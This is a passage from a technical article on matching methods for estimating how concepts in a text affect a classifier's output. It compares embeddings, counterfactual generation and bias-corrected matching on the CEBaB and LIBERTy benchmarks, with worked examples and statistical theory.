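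The elaborate objective also made little difference with ordinary candidates. Gat and colleagues retrained the embedding without each kind of text in turn, and the L2 distance stayed between 0.65 and 0.67. It was 0.66 even when they trained only on real reviews, with nothing written by ChatGPT. So the improvement over the untrained Sentence Transformer, from 0.76 to about 0.65, came mostly from teaching the encoder which reviews share their labels. The choice of training texts mattered only when the candidates included close variants of the original. When human-written counterfactuals were added to the candidates, training without the generated ones doubled the L2 distance from 0.13 to 0.26. When wrong edits were added instead, training without wrong edits raised it from 0.70 to 0.83.

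Counterfactual texts written by ChatGPT gave a much lower error than any matching method, 0.30 with three examples in the prompt. A small model trained on human edits reached 0.28. The argument for matching was its speed. Gat and colleagues needed about four minutes to explain 100 predictions with ChatGPT and 0.27 seconds with the contrastive embedding.

### How many matches to average

Every method in the comparison did better with ten matches than with one, and the methods with the worst matches gained the most. The error of random matching fell by 0.12, that of the contrastive embedding by 0.06 and that of ChatGPT's edits by only 0.02. This is what one would expect if averaging mainly removes noise. Suppose that the k-th match has a systematic error bₖ and an independent random error with variance σ². The expected squared error of the average over K matches is then

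( (b₁ + … + b_K) / K )² + σ²/K

The second term shrinks with every match. The first grows if later matches are worse. Gat and colleagues found that they are, because the error rose steadily with k when they used only the k-th most similar review. With invented values of σ = 0.6 stars and bₖ = 0.01 · k stars, the typical error is 0.60 stars for one match, 0.17 for 20 matches and 0.51 for 100. The measured curve for the contrastive embedding has a similar shape, with its minimum near 20 matches, though it fell much less steeply. For the other spaces, the error rose more slowly after its minimum because their rankings are less informative, so a later match is not much worse than an early one.

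The number of matches that is best for estimating a single text's effect is too high for estimating an average effect. With 400 texts and one match each, averaging over the texts reduces the random error in the example from 0.60 to 0.03 stars, and the systematic error is 0.01. With 20 matches each, the random error falls below 0.01, but the systematic error rises to about 0.10. Using few matches per text is therefore better for estimating the CaCE, even though published comparisons of single-text errors favour ten or more.

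### The reversal on LIBERTy

LIBERTy, which Toker and colleagues published in January 2026, has three synthetic datasets. One consists of interviews with nurses, from which a classifier predicts the risk of workplace violence. Another has forum posts by patients with migraine, sinusitis or influenza, and the third has personal statements by job applicants. The texts average over 300 words. Toker and colleagues trained DeBERTa, T5 and Qwen 2.5 classifiers on 1,500 texts per dataset and prompted two larger models, Llama 3.1 and GPT-4o, without training them. Each matching method averaged three matches. The outcome-trained encoder was a DeBERTa model trained to predict the label, such as the disease.

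The table gives the mean of the same three distance measures, averaged over the datasets.

| Method | DeBERTa | T5 | Qwen 2.5 | Llama 3.1 | GPT-4o | All five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome-trained encoder | 0.16 | 0.27 | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.48 | 0.34 |
| Predicted label probabilities (ConVecs) | 0.34 | 0.38 | 0.47 | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.44 |
| Concept labels (Approx) | 0.38 | 0.36 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.53 | 0.45 |
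| Sentence Transformer | 0.49 | 0.44 | 0.55 | 0.42 | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| DeBERTa without further training | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.56 | 0.42 | 0.59 | 0.51 |
| Generated counterfactuals | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.55 |

Generated counterfactuals had a lower error than every matching method on CEBaB but have the highest error in this table. Outcome-trained matching was no better than chance on CEBaB but is the best method here by a wide margin.

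Toker and colleagues attribute the failure of generated counterfactuals to how each benchmark gets its reference texts. In CEBaB, a crowdworker edited a finished review. A language model given the same instruction makes a similar edit, especially in a short and simple text, so its output is close to the reference. In LIBERTy, a change in one concept first passes through the causal graph, and GPT-4o then writes the whole text again. The editing model's prompt named the concepts that the change might affect and those that had to stay fixed, but the model still had to estimate, for example, how much an applicant's education would change with gender. Matched texts come from the same process as the references, so their concepts occur in the right combinations.

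An earlier experiment by Gat and colleagues fits this account, because references made by editing again favoured a method that edits. In their dataset, GPT-4 wrote the reference counterfactuals by editing tweets, for instance to make a tweet sound as if a farmer had written it. The candidate matches always came from tweets on a different subject. ChatGPT's edits had an error of 0.39, compared with 0.59 for the contrastive embedding and 0.66 for random matches.

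But this account is probably incomplete. CEBaB's crowdworkers sometimes made heavy edits. Abraham and colleagues measured how much of each text had changed, on a scale from 0 to 1, and found one peak at 0.28 and another at 0.77. And on the job applications, generated counterfactuals were better than any matching method for explaining GPT-4o, with an error of 0.43 against 0.50 for the outcome-trained encoder. The wording of the prompt made a small difference. Toker and colleagues tried four prompts on the job applications. The one they chose for the main comparison had an error of 0.57, and one that listed all the other concepts had an error of 0.54, a gap far too small to change the ranking. Google had already replaced the editing model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, by the time the benchmark appeared, so a current model might do better.

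Human annotators could find or infer only 85% of the intended concept values in LIBERTy's job applications, compared with 98% in its interviews and 100% in its forum posts. If an application never mentions the applicant's volunteering, for example, changing that concept may not change what the classifier reads.

### Why outcome-trained matching failed on one benchmark and won on the other

The CEBaB scores look like those of a method that shrinks effects. If matching selects reviews with nearly the same predicted rating, the matched difference is small and its direction is almost arbitrary. The L2 distance then stays moderate, because the error of an estimate near zero is at most slightly larger than the true effect, but the cosine distance is large. The outcome-trained encoder showed this pattern. Its L2 distance of 0.75 was as good as that of Approx, but its cosine distance of 0.73 was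 worse than the 0.60 of random matches.

Shrinkage should also be worst when the classifier being explained works like the encoder, because texts that get equal predictions from one then get equal predictions from the other. This happened on CEBaB, where the cosine distance was between 0.78 and 0.84 for the three classifiers trained on star ratings and 0.63 for the two Llama models, which were not trained on them.

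On LIBERTy, the same kind of resemblance came with a lower error. The outcome-trained encoder had its lowest error on the DeBERTa classifier, which has the same architecture and learned the same task, and its highest on GPT-4o. DeBERTa vectors without further training gave an error of 0.52 on the DeBERTa classifier, so sharing an architecture was not enough. Learning the same task from the same kind of text seems to help, since the encoder then tends to pick up the features the classifier uses, including accidental ones.

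Resemblance explains only part of the method's lead. Without the DeBERTa classifier, the average error is 0.39 for the outcome-trained encoder and 0.46 for ConVecs, so the lead shrinks from 0.10 to 0.07. For Llama 3.1 and GPT-4o alone, the encoder's error is 0.44, compared with 0.48 for the Sentence Transformer. An auditor who wants to explain a large general-purpose model can expect a gain of about 0.04, much less than the 0.16 for DeBERTa suggests.

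A rough calculation for the interviews with nurses shows that severe shrinkage cannot have occurred on LIBERTy. When a concept changes, the absolute changes in DeBERTa's three class probabilities add up to about 0.69 on average. The three changes must sum to zero, so the average L2 size of the effect is at least 0.42. If every estimate were close to zero, the L2 distance and the norm difference would both be about 0.42, and the mean of the three measures would be at least 0.28 even if the cosine distance were zero. The actual error was 0.11. Milder shrinkage is still possible, because estimates with the right direction that were all 40% too small would also give an error of about 0.11.

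The difference between the benchmarks may come from their concepts. Food, service, ambiance and noise all appear in reviews as praise or complaint, so an encoder that predicts star ratings can merge them into a general impression of how happy the reviewer was. A nurse's age, department and licence have less in common, so an encoder that predicts violence from them may represent them in separate directions of its vector. Toker and colleagues suggest something similar, crediting the result to task-specific representations that produce more meaningful neighbours. Neither benchmark tests this directly. Reporting whether the estimated effects are on average smaller than the reference effects would help, but the norm difference discards the sign.

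The error of 0.11 is also lower than this explanation would predict. LIBERTy's references are total effects, so a change in a nurse's gender can also change her department and licence. Approx and ConVecs match on all the other concepts. This holds the department fixed and gives something closer to the direct effect, which puts them at a disadvantage on this benchmark. But the department also affects the risk of violence, so an outcome-trained encoder should tend to match texts from the same department and have the same disadvantage. It would be unwise to treat outcome-trained matching as the best method in general until somebody repeats the experiment with an encoder unlike all the explained classifiers.

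The outcome-trained encoder's lead is also much smaller for average effects. In Toker and colleagues' rankings of concepts by average effect, the encoder ordered 84% of concept pairs correctly, ConVecs 82%, Approx 77% and generated counterfactuals 62%. With seven or eight concepts per dataset, the encoder's lead of two percentage points over ConVecs is about half a pair per ranking. Uniform shrinkage would not affect this score, because it keeps the effects in the same order.

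### Training on matches instead of edits

Matched texts can also serve as training data. Wu, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Proxy Models for Concept-Based Model Explanations*, trained a copy of the explained classifier to predict the original's output on a counterfactual text. In the simpler of their two designs, the copy receives the actual review and a special symbol for the desired change, such as "service becomes positive". They trained it to match the original's output on an approximate counterfactual, which is needed only during training.

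Wu and colleagues used two kinds of approximate counterfactual from CEBaB: human-written edits, and real reviews sampled to have the right concept labels, as in Approx. This makes it possible to measure what is lost when matches replace edits while the rest of the method stays the same. For BERT, the results were:

| Training data | Pairs | L2 | Cosine | Norm difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best earlier method, no counterfactuals in training | – | 0.74 | 0.59 | 0.44 |
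| Sampled reviews with matching labels | 74,574 | 0.63 | 0.46 | 0.39 |
| Human-written edits | 19,684 | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.24 |

Training on sampled reviews beats the earlier methods, including Approx. This is probably because the copy cannot memorise the quirks of every match, so it learns roughly the average output over many matches for similar reviews. This has the same effect as using several matches per text. But the L2 distance is still 40% higher than with human edits, even though there are almost four times as many sampled pairs.

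Some of that gap is not bias in the average effect. A sampled review shares the original's labels but not its style, length or strength of praise, so the copy never learns how these features carry over to the counterfactual text. The ICaCE depends on these features, but they may average out in the CaCE.

The gap may also overstate the advantage of human edits, because the references in the test are human edits too. A model trained on edits can learn the habits of crowdworkers along with the behaviour of the classifier, and both improve its test score. Some workers contributed to both the training and the test reviews. Abraham and colleagues found that a worker's identity had negligible predictive power, but that check would not detect a habit that most workers share.

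## Why close matches are scarce

Even in a good matching space, a text's nearest candidate match may be far away. The space may have too many features for the number of texts, or its features may reveal the target concept, which puts texts with and without the concept in different regions. Collecting more texts slowly reduces the first problem but does not help with the second.

### Three parts of the error

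In *Large Sample Properties of Matching Estimators for Average Treatment Effects*, Abadie and Imbens (2006) worked out how the error of a matching estimator changes as a dataset grows. They assume that the analyst has measured every confounder, so unmeasured features can add to the error they describe.

For simplicity, take N texts with the old value of the concept and match each to one text with the new value. Let z be a text's position in the matching space. Let μ₀(z) be the classifier's average output on texts at z with the old value, and μ₁(z) its average output on texts at z with the new one. A single output differs from the average for its position and concept value by some amount e. The error of the estimated CaCE for such texts is then

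estimate − CaCE = (A − CaCE) + E + B

A = (1/N) Σᵢ ( μ₁(zᵢ) − μ₀(zᵢ) )

E = (1/N) Σᵢ ( e(mᵢ) − e(xᵢ) )

B = (1/N) Σᵢ ( μ₁(z of mᵢ) − μ₁(zᵢ) )

A − CaCE is *effect variation*, which arises because the concept may matter slightly more or less in these N texts than in texts generally. E is *residual noise*, which in medicine includes chance variation in individual patients' outcomes. A fixed classifier always returns the same output for the same text, so here the noise comes entirely from features that the matching space leaves out. Both parts are zero on average, and their typical size shrinks like 1/√N.

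B is the *conditional bias*. It arises because the two texts in a pair differ even in the features the analyst matched on, and it disappears only if the matches are exact.

### Distance and the number of features

Suppose N candidates are spread evenly over k features, each ranging from 0 to 1. A cube with sides of length s contains about N · sᵏ of them, so it needs sides of about N^(−1/k) to contain one. With 1,000 candidates, that length is 0.001 for one feature, 0.1 for three and about 0.5 for ten. So with ten features, the nearest match can differ from the text by a large part of every feature's range. Halving the distance would take 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times as many candidates, or about a million.

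If μ₁ has no jumps or infinitely steep slopes, the bias is at most proportional to the distance, so it shrinks at least as fast as N^(−1/k). Abadie and Imbens proved this rate as a general guarantee. The bias can shrink faster if μ₁ is smooth, because a match with slightly better food is about as likely as one with slightly worse food, and the two errors nearly cancel. They don't cancel completely, because candidates are usually denser on one side. Good food is more common among reviews that praise the service, so the nearest match for a review with mediocre food will tend to have better food. Curvature in μ₁ also leaves an error. Both remaining errors are proportional to the square of the distance, so they shrink as N^(−2/k).

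This argument is weak at the edges of the matching space. A review with the worst possible food can only have matches with equal or better food, so the differences don't cancel. Viel, Truquet and Yamane (2025), in *Convergence rate for Nearest Neighbour matching*, explain that earlier proofs avoided the problem by requiring the features of one group to lie strictly inside the range of the other's. Two groups can't each lie strictly inside the other's range, so those proofs didn't cover estimates that match both groups. Viel and colleagues proved the faster rate without this condition. It is enough, for example, that the range of the features is convex or has a smooth boundary, because then few texts lie near an edge.

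The table shows how many times more texts an analyst needs in order to halve each quantity.

| Features | Distance to the match | Bias, if μ₁ is smooth | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 8 | 2.8 | 4 |
| 4 | 16 | 4 | 4 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 32 | 4 |
| 20 | about 1 million | 1,024 | 4 |

With up to three features, the bias shrinks faster than the standard error as the dataset grows and eventually becomes negligible, so the estimate needs no correction. With four, the two shrink at the same rate. With more than four, the bias shrinks more slowly, so it becomes larger relative to the standard error. An analyst with ten features who collects 100 times as many texts reduces the standard error to 10% of its old value, but the bias only to 40%. She then needs a correction such as the regression adjustment that Abadie and Imbens published in 2011.

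The three-feature rule also limits the number of matches per text. In *Matched Triple-Differences*, Liu (2026) derives from the results of Viel and colleagues that this number must grow more slowly than the square root of the number of candidates with two features, and more slowly than the fourth root with three. These results describe very large datasets and do not show whether 500 texts are enough.

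This bias can occur without confounding. In *Simple and Bias-Corrected Matching Estimators for Average Treatment Effects*, an earlier version of their paper, Abadie and Imbens (2002) point out that the bias generally shrinks no faster in a randomised experiment than in an observational study. In a randomised experiment, the difference between the two group averages is already unbiased, so matching can introduce bias.

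### Exact matches on labels

Concept labels take only a few values, so two texts can match on all of them exactly. If they do, the conditional bias is zero, however many labels there are. But exact matches become harder to find as labels are added, because the number of possible combinations grows quickly.

CEBaB is an easy case for finding close matches. Besides the target concept, it has three others with three possible values each, which makes 27 combinations. Gat and colleagues had about 730 candidates. If a third of them have the new value of the target concept and all combinations are equally common, each combination has about nine candidates.

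LIBERTy's datasets have more concepts. With seven other concepts of three values each, there are 3⁷ = 2,187 combinations, and the benchmark gives explanation methods about 500 texts per dataset. If a third of these have the new value, 167 candidates are available. With equally common combinations, the chance that at least one of them matches a given text exactly is

1 − (1 − 1/2187)¹⁶⁷ ≈ 7%

Raising the chance of a match to 95% would take about 20,000 texts. If the analyst accepts one mismatched label, as Toker and colleagues do, 15 combinations qualify instead of one, and the chance rises to 68%. But most of these matches differ in a measured concept other than the target. Abadie and Imbens note that inexact matches on discrete features cause the same type of bias as inexact matches on continuous ones.

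Real concepts are correlated, so some combinations are much more common than others, and more texts will have exact matches than this calculation suggests. But those will mostly be typical texts. An applicant with an unusual mix of education and experience will rarely have an exact match, and the classifier may treat such applicants differently.

### Embeddings and larger candidate sets

The standard version of BERT represents a text by 768 numbers. If these numbers all varied independently, no dataset of realistic size would contain a close match. In practice they are strongly correlated, so the texts lie near a surface with far fewer dimensions, and the number of texts needed to find a close match depends on the dimension of that surface.

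An analyst can estimate this number from her own data by measuring how the distance to the nearest candidate changes with the number of candidates. If quadrupling the candidates shortens the average distance by 10%, then 4^(−1/k) = 0.9 and k is about 13. Halving the distance would then take about 9,000 times as many texts, so the lower dimension makes close matches possible, but only with a very large number of texts.

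Many of the remaining dimensions, such as the choice of dish, may also be irrelevant to the classifier. A space that contains only what affects the classifier's output needs fewer dimensions. A correct prognostic score has just one dimension, so the scarcity caused by the number of features nearly disappears. This may partly explain why outcome-trained matching did so well on LIBERTy.

Analysts of classifiers can also enlarge the candidate set more easily than medical researchers can, because the explained classifier provides the outcome for any text and another model can label the concepts. When the analyst matches in one direction only, the bias depends on the number of candidates and the standard error mostly on the number of texts she explains. Suppose she explains 400 texts and wants the bias to be about as small as the standard error. Ignoring constants, the standard error is 1/√400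 = 0.05, and with ten features a bias that small requires 20¹⁰ candidates (about ten trillion) under the general rate, or 20⁵ (3.2 million) under the rate for smooth μ₁. A large review site could supply millions of reviews but not trillions, so whether a larger candidate set solves the problem depends on how smooth μ₁ is. Reviews from several sites may also differ in ways that the matching space does not capture.

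### More matches and rematching

Averaging over more matches reduces the residual noise but brings in texts that are farther away. Abadie and Imbens show that the gain is limited. With a single feature, the variance in a large sample is at most 50% above the lowest any method could achieve when using one match, and at most 10% above it when using five. They also found, in data on a job-training programme, that the estimated effect depended heavily on the number of matches.

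Liu shows the trade-off in a simulated policy study with 5,000 people, two features and a true effect of 1. The smallest comparison group makes up about 11% of the sample. Increasing the number of matches from 1 to 8–12, depending on group size, reduced the typical error from 0.154 to 0.139. But it also raised the bias from 0.013 to 0.046 and lowered the share of 95% confidence intervals that contained the true effect from 95% to 92%.

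How much harm extra matches do depends on the number of features. With one feature, the tenth-nearest candidate is on average ten times as far away as the nearest. With ten features, it is only about 30% farther, because the nearest is already distant, so adding matches does little more harm than using only the nearest. This is consistent with Gat and colleagues' results, in which error rose slowly in most matching spaces as they added matches.

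*Rematching Estimators for Average Treatment Effects* (Hui and Chan, 2026) describes a way to use more of the candidates without requiring the same number of matches for every text. Ordinary matching with one match per text leaves many candidates unused. Hui and Chan assign each unused candidate to the text nearest to it, then average over all the candidates each text has received. Suppose the lobster review has one match and is also the closest review to two unused candidates. Its estimate then uses three candidates, while a review in a sparse region keeps its single match.

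Hui and Chan prove that rematching lowers the variance and that the bias still shrinks at least as fast as N^(−1/k), but two biases that shrink at the same rate can differ in size. Rematching assigns every unused candidate to some text, even if the nearest text is far away, and Hui and Chan suggest giving distant candidates less weight. Because rematching does not make close matches less scarce, it is most useful for a small dataset in which noise is the main problem.

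### When the matching space reveals the concept

All these rates assume overlap. Abadie and Imbens require the propensity score, the probability that a text has the new value given its features, to stay at least a fixed distance from 0 and 1 everywhere in the matching space. A text embedding can break this condition because it also represents the words that express the concept. If reviews that praise the service form one cluster and reviews that criticise it form another, collecting more reviews makes each cluster denser but does not close the gap between them.

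Neubrander and colleagues limit the share of texts with a propensity score between α and 1 − α to at most R/α, where R is the lowest possible error rate when predicting the concept from the representation. This follows because even the best guess for a text in that range is wrong with a probability of at least α. If the share of such texts is q, they contribute at least q · α to the error rate, so q · α ≤ R and therefore q ≤ R/α.

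If the best possible predictor mispredicts the service in 4% of reviews, at most 40% of reviews have a propensity score between 0.1 and 0.9. If the predictor is wrong in 10% of reviews, the bound is 100%, so it doesn't limit the share.

Analysts don't know R, but the error rate of any actual predictor on new texts is an upper limit on it, apart from sampling error. A low error rate therefore shows that overlap is poor, but a high one doesn't show that overlap is good, because a better predictor may exist.

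A good matching space should still predict the concept to some extent, because confounding concepts predict it too. In the earlier example, the food was good in 80% of the reviews with positive ambiance and 40% of those with negative ambiance. If the two kinds of ambiance are equally common, someone who knows only whether the food was good will guess the ambiance wrong 30% of the time. If food is the only confounder, a good matching space should also have an error rate of about 30%. An embedding with a 5% error rate must contain information about the ambiance itself, and one with a 45% error rate has lost information about the food. In real data, the analyst does not know what the error rate should be.

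### Masking the words that define the concept

Neubrander and colleagues propose removing the words that express the concept before computing the representation. If the remaining text is related to the concept only through the confounders, the propensity score is no more extreme than one based on the confounders alone.

To test this, Neubrander and colleagues generated documents from 20 topics, which are groups of words that tend to occur together. One topic contained the words that define the concept's presence and another the words that define its absence, and each document used only one of the two. The other 18 topics all affected the outcome and were not equally common in documents with and without the concept. The true effect was 0.5. They estimated the topics in each document from the full text and again after masking, and repeated this 1,000 times.

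With the full text, 99.98% of documents on average had a propensity score below 0.1 or above 0.9. Even in the best run, 96.2% did. After masking, the average was 1.7%. The bias in the estimated effect fell as well:

| Method of adjustment | Full text | Masked text | Concept erased |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.110 | – | – |
| Weighting | 0.090 | 0.009 | 0.110 |
| Regression | 0.019 | 0.009 | 0.110 |

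Weighting counts a document more when its concept value was less likely given its topics. Regression predicts the outcome from the topics and can extrapolate to combinations that never occur. It did fairly well on the full text because the simulated outcomes had the linear form that the regression assumed. Matching probably behaves more like weighting, since it also needs comparable texts on both sides. Viel and colleagues note that matching is in effect a form of weighting, in which a candidate counts more when it matches more texts.

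The simulation is a favourable case for masking, because a known list of words determines the concept. In the lobster review, masking "rude" leaves "Excellent lobster and decor, but … waiter", and the word "but" still shows that the service was bad. Other reviewers describe bad service without typical words, for example by writing that they waited 40 minutes for a glass of water. An analyst could remove every sentence about the service, but this may also remove descriptions of the food.

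The masks themselves can also reveal the concept, for example if complaints contain more masked words than praise does. Neubrander and colleagues therefore used a different procedure for DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT. They replaced the defining words with a placeholder during training, added a penalty for extreme propensity scores, and then applied the trained model to the full texts. This is meant to keep the model from learning to predict the concept from those words. This version loses the theoretical guarantee, but it gave better estimates than applying the model to masked texts.

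### Why erasing the concept fails

A seemingly simpler remedy is to compute the representation from the full text and then erase the concept from it. LEACE does this by changing the representation just enough that no linear predictor can recover the concept.

In the simulation, almost no document had an extreme propensity score after erasure, so overlap looked perfect. But the bias was 0.110 with both adjustment methods, the same as with no adjustment. Confounders predict the concept by definition, so erasing everything that linearly predicts the concept also erases the differences in the confounders.

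Suppose reviewers describe food on a scale from 0 to 10, with an average of 7 in reviews that praise the service and 5 in reviews that criticise it. If an embedding represents both food and service, erasing service makes the two groups' average embeddings equal. In the simplest case, the embedding then keeps only how far each review's food score is from its group's average, so a 7 among the reviews that praise the service looks the same as a 5 among those that criticise it. Matching on the erased embedding would pair these reviews, and they would appear to match closely while still differing by the full two points on food.

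### Keeping only what predicts the outcome

Lin Gui and Victor Veitch proposed another solution in *Causal Estimation for Text Data with (Apparent) Overlap Violations* (2022). They train a language model to predict two outcomes for each text, one with the concept and one without it, and adjust only for these two predictions. This removes information that predicts the concept but not the outcome. The overlap violation is "apparent" because it affects the full text but not the part that needs adjustment.

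The two predictions are prognostic scores, one for each value of the concept. In principle, matching on them solves both problems described in this section. The scores need not reveal the concept, and they reduce the matching space to two dimensions, few enough to need no correction.

A review with a friendly waiter comes with an outcome for friendly service only, so the model has to infer the outcome for rude service from other reviews. Its input also includes the words about the waiter, so its predictions may differ between reviews with friendly and rude waiters for reasons unrelated to confounders.

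Neubrander and colleagues compared this method with masking on Amazon reviews of health and personal care products, using simulated outcomes. The table shows the bias under strong confounding, with propensity scores capped at 0.1 and 0.9 for Gui and Veitch's method.

| Method | Bias, yes-or-no outcome | Bias, numerical outcome | Texts with a propensity score between 0.1 and 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
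| No adjustment | 0.235 | 1.060 | – |
| Gui and Veitch | 0.191 | 0.163 | 2% and 6% |
| Masking | 0.100 | −0.067 | 98% and 88% |

For the numerical outcome, Gui and Veitch's method removed most of the bias and had a slightly lower mean squared error than masking. For the yes-or-no outcome, it removed less than a fifth of the bias, while masking removed more than half but still left considerable bias. The test again used a concept defined by a word list, and each review contained either positive or negative words but never both, so the two groups were unusually easy to tell apart. On real complaints to a US consumer agency, where the concept was cautious wording, Gui and Veitch's method gave 71% of texts a propensity score between 0.1 and 0.9. Concepts that texts express less openly seem to cause less separation.

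To use masking for matching, an analyst would pair reviews by comparing embeddings of their masked versions, then run the classifier being explained on the original reviews. Neubrander and colleagues tested regression and weighting but not matching. Masking would make comparable reviews more likely to exist on both sides, but they would still have to agree on just as many features. The lobster review's nearest match would still describe different food in a different style.

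## Correcting matched differences with a regression

If an analyst can measure how the food in a match differs from that in the lobster review, and estimate how much this difference changes the classifier's output, she can subtract that change from the matched difference. Abadie and Imbens (2011), in *Bias-Corrected Matching Estimators for Average Treatment Effects*, developed this *bias correction* for studies of people, extending an adjustment that Donald Rubin proposed in 1973. The correction keeps the same matches but adjusts their outputs with an *outcome regression*, a model that predicts the output from measured features of the text.

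### The correction step by step

For a review x with the old value of the target concept, z(x) denotes its measured features other than that concept, such as the quality of the food and the length of the text.

1. Find the match m, the most similar text with the new value of the target concept.
2. Among texts with the new value, fit a regression that predicts the classifier's output from the features. Call its prediction μ̂₁(z).
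3. Predict the output for the match's features and for the original review's features.
4. Subtract the gap between the two predictions from the match's actual output, and then subtract the output on the original review as usual.

corrected estimate = f(m) − ( μ̂₁(z(m)) − μ̂₁(z(x)) ) − f(x)

If a review has several matches, the analyst corrects each one and averages the results. If the review originally has the new value, its matches have the old value, so the regression must also be fitted to texts with the old value.

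Suppose the target concept is ambiance, and the only other feature is food quality, scored from 0 to 10. A review with bad ambiance has a food score of 6, and the classifier gives it 3.0 stars. Its match has good ambiance, a food score of 8 and 4.7 stars, so the matched difference is 1.7 stars. Among reviews with good ambiance, the regression predicts 2.6 + 0.25 × food score, which is 4.6 stars for a food score of 8 and 4.1 for a food score of 6. Subtracting this 0.5-star gap from the matched difference gives a corrected estimate of 1.7 − 0.5 = 1.2 stars.

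If the regression is linear, the correction to the average effect is the sum of each feature's slope times its residual imbalance. In the earlier example with BERT, the food changed from negative to positive in 10% of the ambiance pairs, which raised the estimated effect of ambiance from 1.27 to 1.46 stars. With a slope of 1.90 stars for food, the correction is 0.10 × 1.90 = 0.19 stars. Subtracting this returns the estimate to 1.27 stars, so ambiance is again below service, which is at 1.42 stars.

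When concepts interact, it matters that the regression is fitted to texts with the same value of the target concept as the match. In the earlier example, the matched difference for food was 3.1 stars instead of 2.1 because the match, a review with good food, also had better service. Better service adds 1.0 star among reviews with good food, and subtracting this gives the correct difference of 2.1. Among reviews with bad food it adds 1.5 stars, so a regression fitted to those reviews would give a corrected difference of 1.6.

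### How matching and regression share the work

The regression doesn't have to be accurate everywhere. Let μ₁(z) be the classifier's true average output for texts with the new value and features z, and let δ(z) = μ̂₁(z) − μ₁(z) be the regression's error. Apart from noise, the error of the corrected estimate is

δ(z(x)) − δ(z(m))

A regression that predicts half a star too much for every text adds no bias, because the error cancels when one matched text's prediction is subtracted from the other's. As Abadie and Imbens point out, the remaining bias is small if either the match is close or the regression is right. In the linear case with one feature, the remaining bias equals the imbalance in that feature times the error in the slope.

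The table shows how the estimated effect of ambiance changes if the regression underestimates the slope for food. The second row uses all reviews without matching, with the 40-point imbalance in food from an earlier example.

| | No correction | Slope of 1.50 | Correct slope of 1.90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matched reviews, imbalance of 10 points | 1.46 | 1.31 | 1.27 |
| Unmatched reviews, imbalance of 40 points | 2.03 | 1.43 | 1.27 |

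With matched reviews, the wrong slope costs 0.04 stars. Without matching it costs 0.16, enough to put ambiance above service again.

For a single feature, the correction reduces the bias whenever the estimated slope has the same sign as the true slope and is less than twice its size. With several features, correcting for only some of them can increase the bias. In the lobster example, the match's cozy atmosphere added 0.4 stars to the error and its pizza subtracted 0.1, leaving 0.3. An analyst who measured only the food would correct for the pizza and increase the error to 0.4.

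### What the theorem guarantees

With many features, the bias of plain matching shrinks more slowly than the standard error. Abadie and Imbens proved that the error of the corrected estimate shrinks like 1/√N for any number of features. In large samples, this error follows a normal distribution centred on zero, so standard confidence intervals apply. The correction doesn't change the variance in large samples.

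The theorem assumes that the analyst has measured every confounder, that overlap holds and that the number of matches per text is fixed. It also assumes that μ₁ is very smooth and that the regression becomes more flexible as the dataset grows. In their 2002 version, Abadie and Imbens used polynomials with N^ν terms, where ν must be below 2/(3k + 4k²) for k features. With four features and a million texts, this formula allows fewer than two terms, but a linear regression on four features needs five. So the theorem shows that a correction can work in very large datasets, but not which regression to use on a real one. In their application, Abadie and Imbens used linear regression.

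### The job-training data

Abadie and Imbens applied the correction to data from the National Supported Work programme, a job-training scheme in the United States. A randomised experiment found that the programme raised participants' 1978 earnings by about $1,800, with a standard error of $670. Researchers use this result to test other methods by replacing the experiment's control group with people from outside the experiment and checking whether the estimate is similar. Abadie and Imbens took their comparison group from a general household survey, whose members had very different backgrounds from the trainees. Their uncorrected estimates varied with the number of matches, and the linear correction removed this dependence.

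Hui and Chan's estimates show the same pattern. The table gives the estimated effect on earnings in thousands of dollars, with standard errors in brackets.

| Matches per trainee | Plain matching | Corrected matching |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.14 (1.25) | 1.82 (1.26) |
| 64 | −0.32 (0.86) | 2.32 (0.88) |
| Whole comparison group | −3.65 (0.75) | 1.83 (0.77) |

Matching to the whole comparison group gives the difference between the two groups' average earnings, which suggests that training reduced earnings by $3,650. After the regression correction, every estimate is within about $550 of the benchmark. The standard errors hardly change, as the theorem implies.

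In the last row, everyone in the comparison group is a match, so an ordinary least-squares correction with an intercept gives the same estimate as regression without matching. The regression's errors average to zero over the comparison group, and the matches therefore add nothing to its predictions. The regression estimate, 1.83, is as close to the benchmark as the corrected estimate with one match and has a much smaller standard error. The data support correcting a matched comparison, but they don't show that matching improves on a good regression. The standard errors are too large for the data to show a difference of a few hundred dollars in either direction.

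Abadie and Imbens also ran a small simulation modelled on this dataset and judged the methods by bias, root-mean-squared error and *coverage*, the share of confidence intervals that contain the true effect. A simple version of the corrected estimator did well compared with both plain matching and plain regression.

A 95% confidence interval contains the true effect only 83% of the time when the estimate's bias equals its standard error, and 48% of the time when the bias is twice the standard error. The ambiance estimate from 400 pairs had a standard error of 0.04 stars and a bias of 0.19, so fewer than 1% of such intervals would contain the true effect. Correcting with the slope of 1.50 removes about four-fifths of the bias, leaving 0.04 stars, but the intervals are still too narrow and would contain the true effect only 83% of the time.

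### Double robustness

Lin, Ding and Han (2021), in *Estimation based on nearest neighbor matching*, rewrote the corrected estimator in a way that explains why it tolerates mistakes. For N texts with the old value and M matches each, it becomes

(1/N) Σᵢ ( μ̂₁(zᵢ) − f(xᵢ) ) + (1/N) Σⱼ (Kⱼ/M) · ( f(xⱼ) − μ̂₁(zⱼ) )

Here i runs over the texts with the old value, j runs over the candidates, and Kⱼ is the number of times candidate j serves as a match. The first sum is a pure regression estimate, which uses the predicted output in place of the output on the counterfactual text. The second sum adds back the regression's average error on the candidates, giving more weight to those that serve as matches more often.

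Suppose that, of 100 reviews with mediocre food, 75 criticise the ambiance and 25 praise it. If all 75 find their matches among the 25, the 25 have an average weight Kⱼ/M of 3. With these weights, mediocre food is as common among the reviews that praise the ambiance as among those that criticise it. In general, the weights estimate (1 − e(z))/e(z), where e is the propensity score, without the analyst fitting a model for e. If the weights are right, the second sum cancels the regression's average mistake. If the regression is right, its mistakes average to zero at every value of z among the candidates, so the weights don't matter.

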